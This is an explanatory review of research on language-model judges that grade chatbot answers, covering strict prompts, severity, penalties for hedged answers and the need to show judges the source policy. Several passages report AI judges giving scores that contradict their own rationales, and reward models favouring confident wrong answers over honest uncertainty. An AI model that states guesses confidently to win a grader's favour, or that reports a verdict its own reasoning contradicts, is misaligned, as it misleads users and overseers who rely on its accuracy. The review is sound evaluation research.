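Some rationales contradict the scores they accompany. On the first question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students a zero, but its rationales listed partial credit for 86 of them. Qwen3-Coder-30B did the same for 152 of the 357 students it gave a zero. In one case, both human graders had given the student full marks, 12 out of 12. The model gave a 0, although its rationale listed credits adding up to 10 points and described the student as having "completed most tasks correctly". Enforcing the output format would not have helped, since zero is a valid score, and a test of enforcement changed no scores.

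The sentences that made the models collapse are known, but the reason they did so is still unclear. One possible explanation is that the instructions conflicted, in which case removing the breakdown of points should have reduced the conflict and the error. When Habibullah and colleagues removed it on the vision exam, the error rose in all five models they tested, from 13.52 to 19.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. The breakdown may have prompted the judges to give some points. On the other exam, removing it clearly raised the error in two of the five models and made almost no difference in the others.

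Grading one criterion per call did not fix the problem either. On the first 100 students, it reduced Mistral Small's error under the strict prompt only from 27.25 to 26.27, and Llama 3.1 8B still gave everyone zero. Of the four models tested, only GLM-4-32B returned to the usable range. In another attempted fix, the judge graded with both prompts and then settled the differences in a third, neutral call. This brought the errors back to roughly the neutral prompt's level, but it took three calls instead of one.

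Training worked much better. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams. The models' errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points on answers from vision-exam students held out from training. After training, harsh wording raised the error by at most 0.32 points on either exam. But few developers of customer-service chatbots will have thousands of human-graded answers.

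### An exam on which strictness helped

On the machine-learning exam, the strict prompt made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 11.12 to 5.58, though it had more than tripled on the vision exam. On average, the model marked the machine-learning exam 10.44 points too high with the neutral prompt and 1.55 points too low with the strict one.

Most of the improvements occurred because the strict prompt introduced an error that offset the model's over-marking. The more a model over-marked with the neutral prompt, the more the strict prompt tended to help it (a correlation of −0.73 between over-marking and the change in error). A developer who had tested the strict prompt only on the machine-learning exam might have adopted it for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but it would have made the marks on the vision exam much less accurate.

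Lenient wording can do as much harm as strict wording. It raised Gemini Flash-Lite's error on the machine-learning exam from 7.53 to 17.86, because the model's grades there were already too high.

### Strict and lenient roles

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested strictness on writing, using six models as judges. The models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The strict role told the judge to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence. The lenient role asked it to recognise an essay's potential, or to give a summary the benefit of the doubt. The averages over the six models were:

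| | Essays: mean score | Essays: rank correlation with people | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| Ordinary judge | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| Strict role | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| Lenient role | 3.57 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.417 |

With the strict role, scores averaged 0.754 below the human mean on essays and 0.613 below it on summaries. With the lenient role, average scores were within 0.09 of the human mean on both tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that lenient wording has only about a tenth of the effect of strict wording.

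That comparison is misleading, because the ordinary judge already scored below the human raters. Relative to that judge, the strict role lowered scores by 0.61 on essays and 0.26 on summaries, and the lenient role raised them by 0.23 and 0.29. So strict wording had the larger effect on essays, but the two effects were about equal on summaries. The ordinary prompt for summaries already described the judge as "strict and consistent", which may have left less room for the strict role to lower scores.

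The strict role moved the scores away from the human ones but had no statistically significant effect on how the judges ranked the texts. The lenient role gave the scores closest to the human ones because the human raters had been generous, but its rank correlations were slightly lower.

Song and colleagues also paired a strict judge with a lenient one. The two read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four rounds, and the program averaged the results. The essays averaged 2.90, below the midpoint of about 3.15 between the strict and lenient results, so the roles did not cancel out. The rank correlation fell to 0.424. Two neutral judges using the same process stayed closer to the ordinary judge's results, but on average a single ordinary judge still agreed best with the human rankings. A developer who is unsure how strict to be should not expect a debate between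 opposite roles to find the right level.

### Judges differ in severity without being told to

Even with identical prompts, some judges mark much lower than others. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it.

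The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing a judge by correlation would have missed this difference. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and may not be a very good standard. But the 219-point difference is between two judges, so it doesn't depend on the human scores.

On four sets of English essays, the harshest and most generous of 11 judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1%. A range over 11 judges will naturally be wider than a difference between two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much by standard deviation, which allows for this.

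Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points on the Brazilian essays, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when they should have passed by the human reference grades. Telling this judge to be strict would have made things worse.

### Correcting severity with human-graded answers

Sunkavalli's remedy is to have people grade a sample of "anchor" essays and compare their scores with the judge's. If the judge is 148 points too low on average, a program adds 148 points to every later score. The prompt stays the same. This test was exploratory and not part of the original plan. On other essays, it reduced the judges' typical error as follows:

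| Anchor essays | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the gain came from the first few anchor essays, and 30 to 100 seems a reasonable number. With 100, Nova Lite's false fails dropped from 56% of all essays to 10%, but its false passes rose from 1% to 16%. It still put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, because a constant correction can't fix errors in the ranking.

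A single correction may also be wrong for the best and worst work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' scores averaged 62 points too high for the weakest fifth and 216 too low for the strongest fifth. Some of this is a statistical effect, since the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human graders happened to score too high. When Sunkavalli checked the English essays with this effect removed, the pattern held in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the other. Anchor essays should therefore cover the whole range of quality.

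The correction also applies to only one version of a judge. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores measurably. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

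Correcting the total does not fix a problem with the sub-scores. The judge gave each Brazilian essay five sub-scores in a single call, and these were more alike than the essay's quality could explain. One general impression seemed to influence all five. Human raters show the same effect. When Sunkavalli compared judges with two trained human raters on the same English essays, no judge was more affected than the more affected human. An earlier comparison had suggested that the judges were somewhat worse, but it used different essays for the judges and the people.

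When six cheap judges were asked for each sub-score in a separate call, the median leftover correlation between sub-scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports the usual argument for grading one criterion per call, though it doesn't show that the separate sub-scores were more accurate.

### Safer wordings

These studies graded student work, summaries, search passages and legal rulings. None measured how a strictness instruction affects how well a judge catches fabrications in chatbot answers, and the models that collapsed were open-weight, many of them old. The hotel can't use these studies to estimate the size of any effect. It can still avoid the kind of sentence that made the grading worse, since there are clearer ways to say what it wants.

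Suppose the hotel added "Be harsh, and give no credit to an answer that contains any mistake" to the judge's instructions. Answer C invents a five-day deadline but meets both positive criteria, so it scores 0/8 under the hotel's rubric. A judge that obeyed the new sentence would also mark the two positive criteria as not met, and the score would become −8/8. The rubric already penalizes inventions, so the instruction would penalize the same mistake twice. It would also take all the credit from an answer with a trivial mistake.

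It would be safer to say what has to fail and why: "If the answer gives any deadline other than the 48-hour one, mark this criterion as met, even if the rest of the answer is correct, because a guest may rely on it." This specifies what to look for without affecting the other criteria. Weng and colleagues provide some indirect support for being this explicit. When they replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, low-cost judges changed many of their verdicts, almost always in the intended direction. If the hotel wants to penalize inventions more heavily, it can change the weight from −8 to −12 without changing the prompt.

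Instructions about doubtful cases need particular care in a rubric with negative criteria. "When in doubt, mark the criterion as not met" is strict for "States that cancelling within 48 hours costs a fee", but lenient for a criterion that describes a fault. If answer C had said that refunds "usually take about five days", the judge might doubt whether that counts as a deadline, mark the fault criterion as not met and give C full marks. The hotel should either say for each criterion which verdict a doubtful case gets, or let the judge answer "cannot tell" and have a person decide.

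## Why judges reward a confident tone, and how far they do

A judge's grade can depend on how sure an answer sounds as well as on what it claims. Most of the evidence shows that judges penalize hedges, the words that mark a claim as uncertain, although researchers often call this a preference for confidence. Plain statements usually score best, and insisting on a claim can even lower an answer's grade.

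### The same claim with different certainty

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers need answers that make the same claim with different degrees of certainty. The hotel's answer C could have worded its invented deadline in any of these ways:

| Wording | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Refunds arrive within five days." |
| Strengthened | "I am certain that refunds arrive within five days." |
| Weakened | "I'm not sure, but refunds arrive within five days." |

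The hotel's policy contains no such deadline, so a judge that checks for invented deadlines should give all three versions the same verdict. If it flags the weakened version but not the plain one, its verdict depends on tone.

Confident answers often differ from cautious ones in other ways, such as giving more detail or citing an authority. "Under section 7.3, refunds arrive within five days" sounds surer than the same sentence without the citation, but it also adds a claim about section 7.3 that someone could look up. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests confident tone and cited authority separately. One of its false answers cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. Another calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death, which adds emphasis but no evidence. The benchmark labels the correct answer paired with this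 second claim "hedged", but that answer is a plain statement, so the pair can show whether emphasis helps a false claim but not whether a judge penalizes doubt.

Length is less likely to explain a preference for confident answers. Hedging makes an answer slightly longer, so a judge that simply liked long answers would favour the hedged version.

A judge is sometimes right to mark down a hedge. If the policy clearly sets a fee and the chatbot says "I think there may be a fee", the guest has learned less than they should have. A judge could reasonably take off marks for helpfulness, but it should not call the statement false.

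### EMBER

The most direct test of the effect is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Its judges are now old, but its design is still useful. The researchers took 2,000 chatbot answers to factual questions, which people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote a more confident and a less confident version of each answer, using the 20 confident and 20 hedging phrases that chatbots produce most often, and people checked the rewrites. Five judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and replied only "yes" or "no".

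The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that four of the judges passed:

| Judge | Right answers: plain | Right: strengthened | Right: weakened | Wrong answers: plain | Wrong: strengthened | Wrong: weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
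| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Hedging made all four judges less likely to pass an answer, whether it was right or wrong, much as an instruction to grade strictly would. Llama 3 8B failed about half of the right answers that contained a hedge, but it also failed far more of the wrong ones than it did without hedging, so its balanced accuracy only fell from 0.71 to 0.68. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell further, from 0.87 to 0.81.

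The paper describes the fifth judge, GPT-4 Turbo, as an exception that favoured answers with markers of either kind, but its figures for that judge are inconsistent. The overall accuracy of 91.7% on GPT-4's wrong answers would require 51 correct verdicts on one set of 50 answers.

In the other half of the benchmark, the judges saw two answers to an instruction, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. There were 823 such pairs, and each judge saw them in both orders. These are the accuracies of the weakest and strongest judges:

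| Right answer | Wrong answer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Weakened | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Plain | Strengthened | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Strengthened | Plain | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Weakened | Strengthened | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Weakened | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |

Wording the right answer more emphatically made both judges less likely to choose it. Judges had the most trouble when a hedged right answer was paired with a plainly stated wrong one, and all five did better when the wrong answer was emphatic. So a fabrication is most likely to get past these judges if it is stated plainly, without emphasis.

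GPT-4o was the steadiest judge on these pairs, and the researchers conclude that more capable models are more robust. The single-answer results fit that conclusion less well. GPT-4o dropped 19 points on GPT-4's right answers when they were hedged, while Llama 3 70B dropped only 3.

Some of the weakeners change more than the tone. "Seems unlikely" made up 6.7% of them, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" made up 10.3%. A judge might fairly fail an answer that begins by saying it can't answer. But the hedges hardly affected people given the same task. Nine graders, three for each wording, marked 100 answers with 87.3% accuracy on the plain and strengthened versions and 87.0% on the weakened ones.

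The penalty can reverse a comparison between chatbots. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers only, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A developer who chose chatbots this way would be selecting against those that admit doubt.

### Hedging in job interviews

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) later found a large hedging penalty in a different setting, job interviews. The researchers used 100 interview questions, each with a hedged and a confident answer, and had seven open-weight models score answers from 1 to 5. Each model scored 20 interviews in each style, with ten randomly chosen answers per interview.

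Every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, which is 20% lower than the 3.28 average for confident answers. The abstract's figure of 25.6% seems to express the same gap as a share of the lower score. The gap was not smaller in larger models. It was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.3 points, and narrowest for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, at about 0.4.

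The answers in some pairs differ in more than tone. Asked about juggling several projects, the hedged candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks", while the confident one mentions using task management tools, and the scoring guide rewards good examples. In an interview, "I'm fairly comfortable using Python" also claims less skill than "I know how to use Python". The true effect of tone is therefore probably smaller than 0.67 points, but these pairs can't show by how much.

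The study does show how hedging can affect a judge's other impressions. In a sample of 11 confident and 11 hedged interviews, Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of the confident interviews and none of the hedged ones. It credited 7 of the confident candidates with at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of the hedged ones.

### False references and factual errors

If judges simply trusted whatever sounded authoritative, a bad reference should raise an answer's score. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found the opposite. They started with good answers to 50 questions and had GPT-4o add one flaw or stylistic feature at a time. Six judges then scored the results from 1 to 10. These are the averages from the GPT-4o judge:

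| Version of the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.12 |
| Wordier | 8.78 |
| With a factual error | 4.00 |
| With an incorrect or irrelevant authoritative reference | 3.94 |

Newer judges also marked factual errors down heavily. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 8.96 to 3.22, and GPT-5.1's fell from 9.20 to 3.38.

These results conflict with much other research on authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt included a warning about them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both language models and people. One possible reason is that the original answers in Gao and colleagues' test already scored above 9, so a reference had little room to raise the score.

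Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge had first given it at least 9 out of 10, so it is hard to see how the same kind of judge could then give those answers an average below 4. The direction of the result may be right, but the size of the drop is doubtful. The study shows that some judges catch errors in answers that sound authoritative. It does not show whether tone affects them, because it did not compare confident and hedged versions of the same claim.

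### What JudgeProfile measures

The broadest recent data on tone come from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as assertiveness or hedging. For each quality, they then calculated how often the answer with more of it was also the one labelled better in the original dataset:

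| Quality | Answer with more of it was the one labelled better |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 78.8% |
| Calibration (certainty that fits the evidence) | 75.2% |
| Confidence | 65.2% |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% |
| Qualification | 64.6% |
| Acknowledged limits | 58.5% |
| Hedging | 54.3% |

For the 64.9% figure, the judges only identified which answer was more assertive. The labels came from people, other models or benchmarks' own standards, so the figure is not the rate at which judges choose the more assertive answer.

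Assertiveness and hedging can both score above 50% because the figures cover different pairs. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if the judge gave the same answer in both orders. A fuller answer may also contain both more firm statements and more caveats. Either way, the labels don't support a simple rule that people prefer confidence and dislike caution.

In another part of the study, Cao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each judge's overall choice from its 87 comparisons, with weights scaled to average 1. A correct final answer had a weight of 3.94 and calibration 1.94, while confidence had 0.83, assertiveness 0.64 and hedging 0.57. The weights don't show whether a judge rewards or penalizes a quality, only how much it affects the choice. They suggest that tone has little influence of its own once correctness is taken into account.

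Hedging could still lower a score indirectly. If a judge mistakes a hedge for a sign of error, it will report the hedged answer as less correct, and the statistical model will count the penalty under correctness. JudgeProfile's design can't detect this, but EMBER's can, because the researchers knew which answers were right.

### Why hedged answers lose marks

One explanation is that a judge that can't check a claim relies on tone, which is easier to recognize than truth. JudgeProfile offers some support for this. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.0% of the time on which answer was more assertive and 89.4% of the time on which hedged more, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

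But this can't be the whole explanation, because EMBER's judges had a reference answer for the factual questions and still failed many correct answers that were hedged. *Grounded but Not Immune* also reports that judges sometimes reached the wrong verdict after checking the facts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but failed the job after reading a false note from a supposed expert.

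Forceful wording may also matter less than apparent support. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images, keeping the image, question and answer fixed. On average, an ordinary, plausible explanation moved the judgments about as far as a deliberately persuasive one. For the hotel, an invented clause might be more dangerous with a sensible-sounding reason than with "definitely" in front of it.

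Another explanation is how developers train the models. Many chatbots learn partly from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and strengthened ones 0.82, with weakened ones lower still. This is the same order as in EMBER. People's choices in the training data were biased against weakeners but not in favour of strengtheners, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models compared answers that differed only in a stated confidence score, and they consistently favoured the higher score.

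*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested still preferred direct wrong answers to uncertain ones. When the right answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The matching order makes this the best-supported explanation, but the evidence is indirect. A reward model differs from a prompted judge, and these studies did not compare one judge before and after preference training. People also tended to reject hedged answers when choosing the better of two, but EMBER's human graders ignored hedges when marking answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that learned from people's choices between two answers may also penalize hedges when marking correctness.

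*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study, found that reward models and language-model judges favoured vague answers more often than people did. If a hotel's chatbot answers "Refund times can vary", it commits the hotel to almost nothing without admitting doubt. So judges may penalise phrases such as "I'm not sure" but not answers that smoothly avoid the question.

The rubric could also lead judges to penalize hedging. Generic rubrics often include directness and completeness, and a hedge can look like a lack of both. Kharchenko and colleagues told the judge to look for "clarity, relevance, and depth" and reserved the top score for answers that showed competence consistently and independently, so it isn't surprising that "I think" did badly. But EMBER's judges had only to decide which answers were correct, and they penalized hedging too. Gao and colleagues found that a detailed rubric produced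 lower scores overall than a one-line prompt but about the same relative penalties on altered answers. None of these studies graded the same plain and hedged answers with and without directness in the rubric, which would be a proper test.

### How well tone predicts errors

A penalty for hedging would do less harm if hedged answers were usually wrong and unhedged ones usually right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people marked the answers and recorded any unprompted hedges.

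The models answered 1,169 of the prompts. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were wrong more often, so a hedge is a real warning sign, but 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. A judge that failed every hedged answer and passed every other one would catch about a quarter of the errors and fail 11% of the right answers, for a balanced accuracy of only 0.57.

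Sadi and colleagues report a similar AUROC of 0.56, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The models also didn't hedge much more when they had to guess what the question meant. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time for the incomplete questions and 22.3% for the clear ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

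The exact numbers depend on the set-up and the model. The researchers deliberately left half the questions incomplete, which raised the error rate. They also asked for concise answers and turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the models may have hedged less than usual. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5%.

The 390 wrong answers without a hedge matter more for the hotel, because a fabricated clause will usually be stated without a hedge too. If the judge is more lenient when an answer sounds confident, it will be more lenient in the row of the table that contains three quarters of the errors.

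### Telling the judge to ignore tone

The simplest remedy, which two of the studies tried, is to add a sentence to the prompt. The EMBER researchers warned the judges that "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." They also had the judges reason in writing before the verdict. Both changes made the judges steadier, but neither removed the effect. The warning is also a little odd, since it suggests that the markers are a trick when they may be accurate.

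Kharchenko and colleagues used a longer instruction, which told the models to give equally strong answers the same rating whether or not they contained hedges. They then added written reasoning and three examples of pairs that deserved equal scores. Finally, they fine-tuned the models that they had the resources to train. The table gives the average gap between confident and hedged answers, in points:

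| Remedy | All seven models | The five models they could train |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Instruction | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Instruction, reasoning and examples | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 0.23 |

The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the gap by 65.8%. That figure compares five models after training with seven before it, and one of the two models left out after training was Llama 3.3 70B, which had the widest gap. When the same five models are compared before and after, the reduction is 59%.

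The averages don't show that the remedies failed for some models. The instruction alone widened the gap for two models. Adding reasoning and examples left Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with wider gaps than they had with no remedy.

A more basic problem with fine-tuning is that it trained the models to give both versions of an answer the same score but didn't reward the correct score. A model that gave every answer a 3 would score both versions the same, yet be useless as a judge. Tests of a judge fine-tuned this way should therefore measure its accuracy as well as its reaction to hedges.

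*One Bias After Another* reports a better outcome for reward models, with a correction that reduced the bias against uncertainty in every model tested. After the correction, a model still preferred direct answers to uncertain ones where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but it preferred the uncertain ones where it had ranked the plain answers wrongly. This is closer to what a developer should want, because an unjustified hedge is still a fault. But the method changes a reward model's scores, so the result doesn't show that a prompt could do the same for a judge.

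### Credit for a justified "I don't know"

Even a judge that is indifferent to tone can encourage false confidence if its scoring rule gives nothing for admitting ignorance. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and "I don't know" earns c points. A chatbot with probability p of being right gains by guessing whenever

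p − (1 − p)w > c, which is the same as p > (w + c) / (1 + w)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the guess must have more than a 50% chance of being right. If "I don't know" also earns half a point, that threshold rises to 75%.

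Credit for admitting uncertainty has to depend on the case. If a guest asks when a refund will arrive and the hotel's policy gives no date, the rubric could include "Says that it can't confirm when the refund will arrive (+4)". If the guest asks about the cancellation fee, which the policy does state, "I don't know" should earn nothing. A general criterion such as "Acknowledges uncertainty" would reward a chatbot for adding "I'm not sure" to every answer. Zhang and colleagues' annotators avoided this problem in their criteria for the loan question that gave no interest rate.

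Human graders can get this wrong as well. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the rubric said that a request for clarification counted as declining to answer, but both graders marked many such requests as incorrect. The researchers had to relabel 247 replies, of which 238 were responses to incomplete questions. In the sample they both graded, the two graders made the same mistake on all 19 replies of this type, so their agreement concealed it.

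The arithmetic is a good reason to include a criterion for justified abstention, but none of these studies measured whether such a criterion makes a judge fairer to hedged answers or leads developers to choose more honest chatbots.

### Grading the claims instead of the prose

A third approach keeps the tone away from the judge. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind to mark answers:

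1. One call copies the final answer, the stated confidence and the reasoning into separate fields. If the chatbot declined to answer, the call records "ABSTAIN".
2. Another call compares the final answer with the correct one, and returns right or wrong.

In the hotel example, the first call would turn "I'm not sure, but refunds arrive within five days" into the claim "refunds arrive within five days" and a note that the chatbot expressed doubt. The judge would then receive the same claim for the plain, strengthened and weakened versions. The hotel could grade the expressed certainty as a separate criterion and decide how much less to penalize a made-up claim when it is hedged than when it is stated plainly.

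Models seem able to read degrees of certainty. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick estimated how likely a statement was to be true from its hedging words. It consistently gave phrases such as "almost certain" higher values than "unlikely". This shows that a judge can notice a hedge and put a number on it, but the hedge may still affect its verdict.

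The extraction step can introduce errors. For example, "You may be able to get a refund" could well be true, but if the first call shortens it to "You can get a refund", the judge will fail the chatbot for a claim it didn't make. The instructions should therefore distinguish doubt about a claim ("I'm not sure, but…") from words that are part of the claim ("may", "usually", "up to").

The 2026 paper marks answers by extraction but doesn't compare this with grading the full text, so the benefit of extraction for hedged answers is still unmeasured. The hotel could easily measure it by writing plain and hedged versions of the same 50 answers and counting how many verdicts change between versions under each method. At best, extraction would make the judge treat the two versions alike. The judge would still need the policy to detect that neither version should mention five days.

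## What a judge must be shown to recognise a fabrication

A fabricated detail often looks no different from a true one. "Refunds arrive within five days" is clear and plausible, and it would be true at many hotels. To recognise it as an invention, a judge has to compare it with something outside the answer, which can be the source material, a criterion that states the correct fact, a database or search engine, or the judge's memory of its training data. Memory is the least reliable of these, and it is no use for checking a private document such as a hotel's policy.

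*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of a false statement that sounds cautious. A user asked the average cost of adding a storey to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that, based on them, the cost could not be determined. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $500. The cautious tone could not show whether the answer was true, since a good chatbot also declines to guess when it lacks information.

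### Judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran this kind of comparison on seven public datasets. Each judge graded the same answers with and without the material the answers had to respect, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

The clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Showing the document to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini but was hardly more accurate without the document.

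The low scores are unsurprising, because nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without reading it. A more expensive model did not make up for the missing document. Even with the document, the judges were wrong about a fifth of the time.

Withholding the source also causes false alarms. Without the document, the judge wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims, compared with 15% when it had the document. In error-free answers written from retrieved passages, judges without the passages flagged 73% to 80% of the text, compared with 25% to 57% for judges that had them. The prompt told these judges which kinds of error to look for, which may have led them to flag more text. A judge without the hotel's policy might be as likely to flag the real 48-hour rule as the invented five-day deadline.

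Checking an answer for internal contradictions does not make up for a missing source. When Kumar and colleagues added this check to a judge that could not see the source, the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The false answers were consistent with themselves and contradicted only the source.

Showing the judge the source did not always help. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations out of English, showing the judge the original sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

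Some of the study's other figures are less certain, because a small model had to decide whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. The source raised the number of errors found from 366 to 514 out of 562 under a generous matching rule, but brought no gain under a stricter rule based on quoted text. The result for the 1,100 claims did not involve this matching.

Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 predictions in advance, each with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their threshold. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from cybernetics, the study of control systems, failed. The basic gap between judges with and without the source held up. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when the team wrote them.

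### When a chatbot acts on the judge's complaints

A judge without the source can do more damage if a chatbot rewrites its answers to satisfy it. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions containing requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each response, and the model that had written it then revised it:

| Feedback to the model | Requirements met afterwards |
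|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| "Revise", with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| A correct list of the failures, from the program | 90% |

The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. With feedback from the judge that saw only the response, the models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements they had already met. In a separate run on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over successive rounds of this feedback.

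Few real judges would have so little information. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if the requirements were in a separate system prompt. Acting on the judge's complaints still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. A hotel would have much the same arrangement if it kept its policy in the chatbot's instructions and showed the judge only the guest's question.

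Judges with access to the source did not always give useful feedback. On factual questions, feedback from Gemini with the source raised the share of correct answers by only 1.3 points, which could be chance, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 15.7 points.

### How much of the source the judge needs

The judge may need only a small part of a long source. On 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full text. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result did not meet the standard the team had set. When the judge instead received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

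Showing a judge the wrong document is worse than showing it none. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 with no document to 20.9 with a document from a different question, but fell to 7.5 with the right document. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right one did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and had the judge cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, but errors found also fell by half a point. Having the judge restate the source before grading reduced accuracy on long summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

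These results suggest that a company with hundreds of pages of rules can send its judge just the relevant passages. But an excerpt can't prove that the full policy has no section 7.3. If the policy is short enough to fit in the prompt, as a hotel's probably is, it is safer to include all of it.

### Stating what counts as an error

The judge also needs to be told what to report. On the same 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of including or leaving out the question, the source and a statement of the requirements. Including the source accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point gain in errors found. Stating the requirements had the largest effect on false alarms, removing 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither. The team did this analysis after its original prediction had failed, so the findings need to be replicated on other data.

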